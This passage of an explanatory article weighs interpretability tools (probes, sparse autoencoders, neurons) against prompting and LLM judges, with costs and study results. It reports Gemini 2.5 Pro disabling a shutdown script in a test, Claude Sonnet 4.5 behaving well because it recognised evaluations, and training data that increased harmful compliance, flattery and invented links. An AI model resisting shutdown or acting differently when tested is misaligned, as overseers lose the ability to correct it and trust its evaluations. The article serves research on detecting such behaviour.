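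Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, again mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They chose conditions in which autoencoders seemed likely to help, such as very little training data, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. For each task they picked the best method on a validation set, first from standard baselines alone and then from the baselines plus autoencoder probes. Autoencoder probes won on some tasks, but adding them to the options did not consistently improve AUROC. The researchers also found that autoencoders could expose mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in a dataset, though they got similar results when they tried simpler methods for the same purposes.

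The natural alternative to steering a model through its internals is a written instruction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method could make Gemma 2 2B and 9B include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts from lists of autoencoder features. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, how well it followed the user's request, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall. A second test measured how well each method detected the concept in a text.

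| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for the purpose | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The difference in means, about the simplest internal method, is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It detected concepts slightly better than prompting did and far better than the autoencoder features, even though the concepts came from those features' labels. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature instead of relying on its label, detection rose above 0.9, which suggests that much of the problem was in the labels.

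Choosing features more carefully also improves steering, because a feature that is active on texts about a concept doesn't necessarily push the model to write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, kept only features with a suitable effect on the output. This raised the autoencoder's score on Gemma 2 9B from about 0.17 to 0.51, while prompting scores about 1.07. The later work shows that the original comparison understated how well autoencoders can steer, but it doesn't give an ordinary developer a reason to use one instead of writing an instruction.

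Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire have publicly discussed why autoencoder features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. The notes to their interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, list this as a topic.

### Why a probe costs so little

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

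score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The model has already computed every *x* to write its answer, so the probe adds only the multiplication and addition. In Llama 3.3 70B, *n* is 8,192, so the probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the model itself takes about 140 billion, roughly two for each parameter. A separate judge has to process the conversation from the beginning, and even a small one with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many as the probe.

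In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to spot conversations that might lead to significant harm. They used synthetic conversations for training and tested the probes on several kinds of realistic data that the probes had not seen. By AUROC, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same job, with about a millionth of the computation.

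Customers' bills will not fall by a factor of a million. The calculation behind that figure assumes that the company already runs the model and can read its activations. A company whose main model is closed has to run a second model to probe, as Rakuten does, and that model has to read all the text. This is why Rakuten's probe was only ten times cheaper than the cheapest LLM judge in its comparison. A company that uses a probe also needs labelled examples and someone to maintain it.

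McKenzie and colleagues suggest using a probe as a first filter and sending only the conversations it flags to a more expensive model. Suppose the example shop runs an open-weight model and wants to check all 500,000 monthly requests, of which 5,000 break a rule. As in the earlier example, its LLM judge catches 80% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The judge costs half a cent per conversation. The shop's probe catches 90% of the bad conversations, with the same false-alarm rate as the judge.

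| Method | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Monthly judge cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 4,000 | 24,750 | $2,500 |
| Probe alone | 4,500 | 24,750 | $0 |
| Probe first, then judge | 3,600 | about 1,240 | $146 |

The combination misses 400 more bad conversations than the judge alone, but gives staff about 23,500 fewer false alarms to read. These figures are based on the assumption that the probe and the judge make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both are likely to misclassify the same confusing conversations, so the second check would remove fewer false alarms.

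If the probe cost $10,000 to build, the combination's savings over a judge that reads everything would cover that cost in a little over four months. A shop that only wants to know its failure rate can skip the probe and have the judge read a 10% sample for $250 a month. Checking every conversation makes sense when the shop will act on each flag, for instance by holding a refund until a person reviews it.

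### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

A probe can become less accurate when live traffic differs from its training examples. Google DeepMind encountered this problem while preparing probes to catch people using Gemini for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long.

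Long inputs could cause errors because a probe scores each token, and those scores must be combined into one verdict. Averaging them can miss a 50-token malicious request inside 50,000 tokens of harmless code, because the request makes up only 0.1% of the average. Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless 500-token conversation would trigger one about 5% of the time and a 50,000-token conversation about 99% of the time.

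Kramár and colleagues designed new ways to combine the scores that handle long inputs much better. They also tested the probes on conversations with several turns, on known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and against attackers who adapted to the defence. The probes needed varied training data as well as a better design. Pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy for the money. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Google can afford that engineering and has enough traffic to learn what its users' inputs look like. A small company that trains a probe on a few thousand made-up conversations should expect worse results.

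### Detecting without explaining

None of this requires knowing how the model works. A probe for the missed returns deadline wouldn't show the shop which steps in the model computed that the deadline had passed, or whether the model used that result when it granted the refund. Goodfire's probes for Prima Mente had the same limitation.

A probe may not detect exactly what it is labelled as detecting. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used probes for single formatting habits, such as bold text or emoji, to filter a model's training data. Filtering with one probe also reduced the other formatting habits, because each probe was responding to decorated text in general. Testing only how well the "bold" probe recognised bold text would not have revealed this.

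To go beyond detection and find a cause, the shop would have to steer the model along the probe's direction, so that it represents an order delivered 41 days ago as one delivered ten days ago, and check whether the agent's decisions change. A company that only wants an alarm has no reason to pay for this experiment, which costs far more than running the probe.

### Predicting what training will teach

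Bhalla and colleagues' main experiment is the most direct attempt so far to use internals for something that ordinary tests can't do. The goal is to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before anyone trains on it. The experiment uses Ai2's Dolci dataset, which has about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Developers use such pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to be more likely to write responses like the preferred ones.

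The method has four steps:

1. Run both responses in each pair through the model before training, and record which autoencoder features are active.
2. Group features that tend to occur together, and group pairs whose responses cover similar topics.
3. For each combination of the two, compare how often the features appear in preferred and in rejected responses.
4. Subtract the same difference in the rest of the dataset, which removes general effects such as preferred responses being longer.

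Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusal features score −0.30 for stories about crime and −0.05 elsewhere, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference, −0.25, predicts that training will make the model less willing to refuse requests presented as crime stories. An engineer can then inspect the pairs responsible.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in broad changes (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58. Some of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

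The method found that DPO on Dolci made the model comply with more harmful requests, flatter users who sent nonsensical physics theories, and add links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics. Its oddest discovery, which nobody would have written a test for, was a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

The baselines are less satisfying. Bhalla and colleagues compare the trained model with the same model before DPO. This shows that the training caused the changes, but not that predicting them required the model's internals. Many of the broad changes are in formatting, stock refusals and an "assistant-like" tone. A short program might predict many of these by counting bold text, emoji and phrases such as "I can't help with that" in the two sets of responses. For the subtler changes, the obvious alternative is a language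 model that reads a sample of the response pairs and predicts what a model would learn from them. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, its own account of the work, Goodfire argues that such a reader has to guess what the model will learn, while Goodfire can measure it. That is plausible, but Goodfire gives no numbers for the comparison. The headline result also uses the same autoencoder, and prompts from the same dataset, to measure both predictions and outcomes, which makes them more likely to agree.

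There is some evidence from other work that autoencoders beat language models at this kind of search. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an autoencoder method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings about real datasets as its baselines, a result quoted in *Interpretability as a new paradigm for data science*. The method used between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods based on language models. The autoencoders worked on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of whole texts, and the aim was to learn about the data rather than about a model. The result therefore supports Goodfire's choice of tool, but not its stronger claim that a developer must examine data using the internal representations of the particular model it is going to train.

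Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen, one of the study's main contributors, as saying that the researchers could change one part of the training pipeline and measure the effect against Ai2's official models. Anyone can run the missing comparison by giving a language model the same pairs and the same budget, asking it for ranked predictions, and scoring both lists against the same trained model.

### Fixing what the predictions find

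Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways to stop a model learning the unwanted behaviour. Two of them need no access to internals. One is to filter out the responsible examples. The other, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model attributes it to the instruction and drops it when the instruction is gone. A third method steers the model during training. The fourth, reward shaping, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

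new reward = old reward − λ × (score for the unwanted behaviour)

The researchers first planted behaviours in the model. After they edited the answers to 5% of the prompts so that each included goblins, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on one set of tests. All four methods reduced the planted behaviours, though filtering individual tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

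The real problems were harder. In tests on harmful requests, using models from two families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of these requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. The score in the reward-shaping formula came from inside the model, but an LLM judge could in principle supply it instead, because the responses in Dolci are fixed texts. At half a cent each, scoring 520,000 responses would cost $2,600. The experiment shows that a penalty works better than a prompt, but leaves open whether the penalty has to come from activations.

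Even the best method helped only a little with behaviours tied to particular prompts. The researchers tried to reduce four of these: the physics flattery, the invented links, questionable fan fiction, and recognising which benchmark a question came from. All four declined on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable. Removing matching examples did not stop the model from shifting towards the fan fiction, perhaps because it had seen many similar stories earlier in training. Goodfire concedes that it can find more problems than it can fix, and names improving this as its first priority. A warning may still be useful to a buyer, because a developer who knows about the invented links can delay the release or write a test for them.

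### Pragmatic interpretability

The mixed results changed how Google DeepMind's team works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should stop trying to explain a network completely and choose a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. They should then try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the network's internals. The team now thinks it was wrong to judge its autoencoders by how closely they reproduced the activations, because nobody knew how close was close enough to be useful.

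Two of the team's examples support different conclusions. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that the shutdown did, it always complied. They had planned to use more elaborate methods if necessary, but didn't need them.

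The other example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found the direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The outputs alone had been misleading, and reading more of them would not have helped. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same case to argue for simple tools. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, points out that plain steering worked better than more complex methods. Autoencoders did not beat it, despite years of work on them.

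Some researchers object that this standard will select the wrong work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has to beat black-box methods despite having extra overhead, so the projects that survive are those that improve a score rather than produce understanding. Another critic, in a comment on the DeepMind post, doubts that Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by its likely uses within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research sometimes leads to the largest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They think interpretability already has more than enough of it because researchers enjoy it.

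Whether internals-based methods should have to beat simpler baselines is a hard question for researchers, but a customer paying for a fix should clearly compare it with the other available fixes. The objection to requiring this still matters commercially, because vendors who have to beat the baselines on every sale may stop developing tools that could one day explain something no baseline can.

### The dispute over readable neurons

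In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had made interpreting neural networks harder than it is. He returns to studying individual neurons, the units in a model's layers that each have a single activation. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those concepts. Cammarata thinks this explanation was mostly wrong. In a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold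 for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

If he is right, costs could fall considerably, because neurons are already part of the model, while Ember needed a separately trained autoencoder for each model.

The essay spread quickly, and prominent researchers pushed back. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind AxBench, said the post was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the post would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the outlook significantly.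 Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the news was not a full solution, that questions remained about combinations of neurons, and that technical results would follow.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. Assuming an initial loss of 2, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token fell by about 6%.

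The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, for example, comparing them with passages about Utah would be harder than comparing them with random text. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

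These tests answer Potts's complaint about a hunch, at least for one model. They answer Hilton's less well, because a label for each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them combine into a decision. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) removed neurons from 23 open models until the loss rose by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At 286,000 per token, the lamp conversation's 2,400 input tokens would involve nearly 700 million labelled neuron activations. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its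 active neurons rather than 7.8%.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results depend on, and proposes a test that any buyer could adopt: does the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt? Goodfire's descriptions predict when a neuron fires. For the shop, the useful prediction is when the agent will give away money.

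In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, support part of Cammarata's case. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on practical tasks. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering open-weight models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a fine-tuned model.

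A developer without labelled data can therefore get a usable detector with almost no work, though training one is better if labels are available. The results for sparse autoencoders are similar, except that those must first be trained, which takes a lot of compute, while neurons are already part of the model.

### What a buyer should try first

An application developer with a known fault should start with the cheap methods, even if convinced that an internal diagnosis would work, because the cheap methods often solve the problem. Suppose that reading transcripts and rerunning conversations costs $500 and solves the problem 70% of the time, and that an internal diagnosis costs $4,000. Trying the cheap methods first would cost $500 plus 30% of $4,000, or $1,700 on average, compared with $4,000 for going straight to the diagnosis.

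Probes are worth buying when a company handles a high volume of traffic, can read the model's activations, and will act on each flag. The buyer should ask for the probes to be tested on its own traffic, including the longest conversations, against a cheap LLM judge and a small fine-tuned classifier. It should pay for a sparse autoencoder as a detector only if the autoencoder beats a plain probe on the same data.

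The case for paying more is strongest when buyers can't get the answer they need from the model's outputs. Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved well because it recognised the tests. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem with "unlearning", which is supposed to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who relied on the model's answers would have believed it was gone. Outputs also can't help someone about to train on hundreds of thousands of examples, because the trained model doesn't exist yet. Buyers with these problems mostly train models themselves, and they have good reason to try a product like Silico if they also give the same data to an ordinary language model and compare the results.
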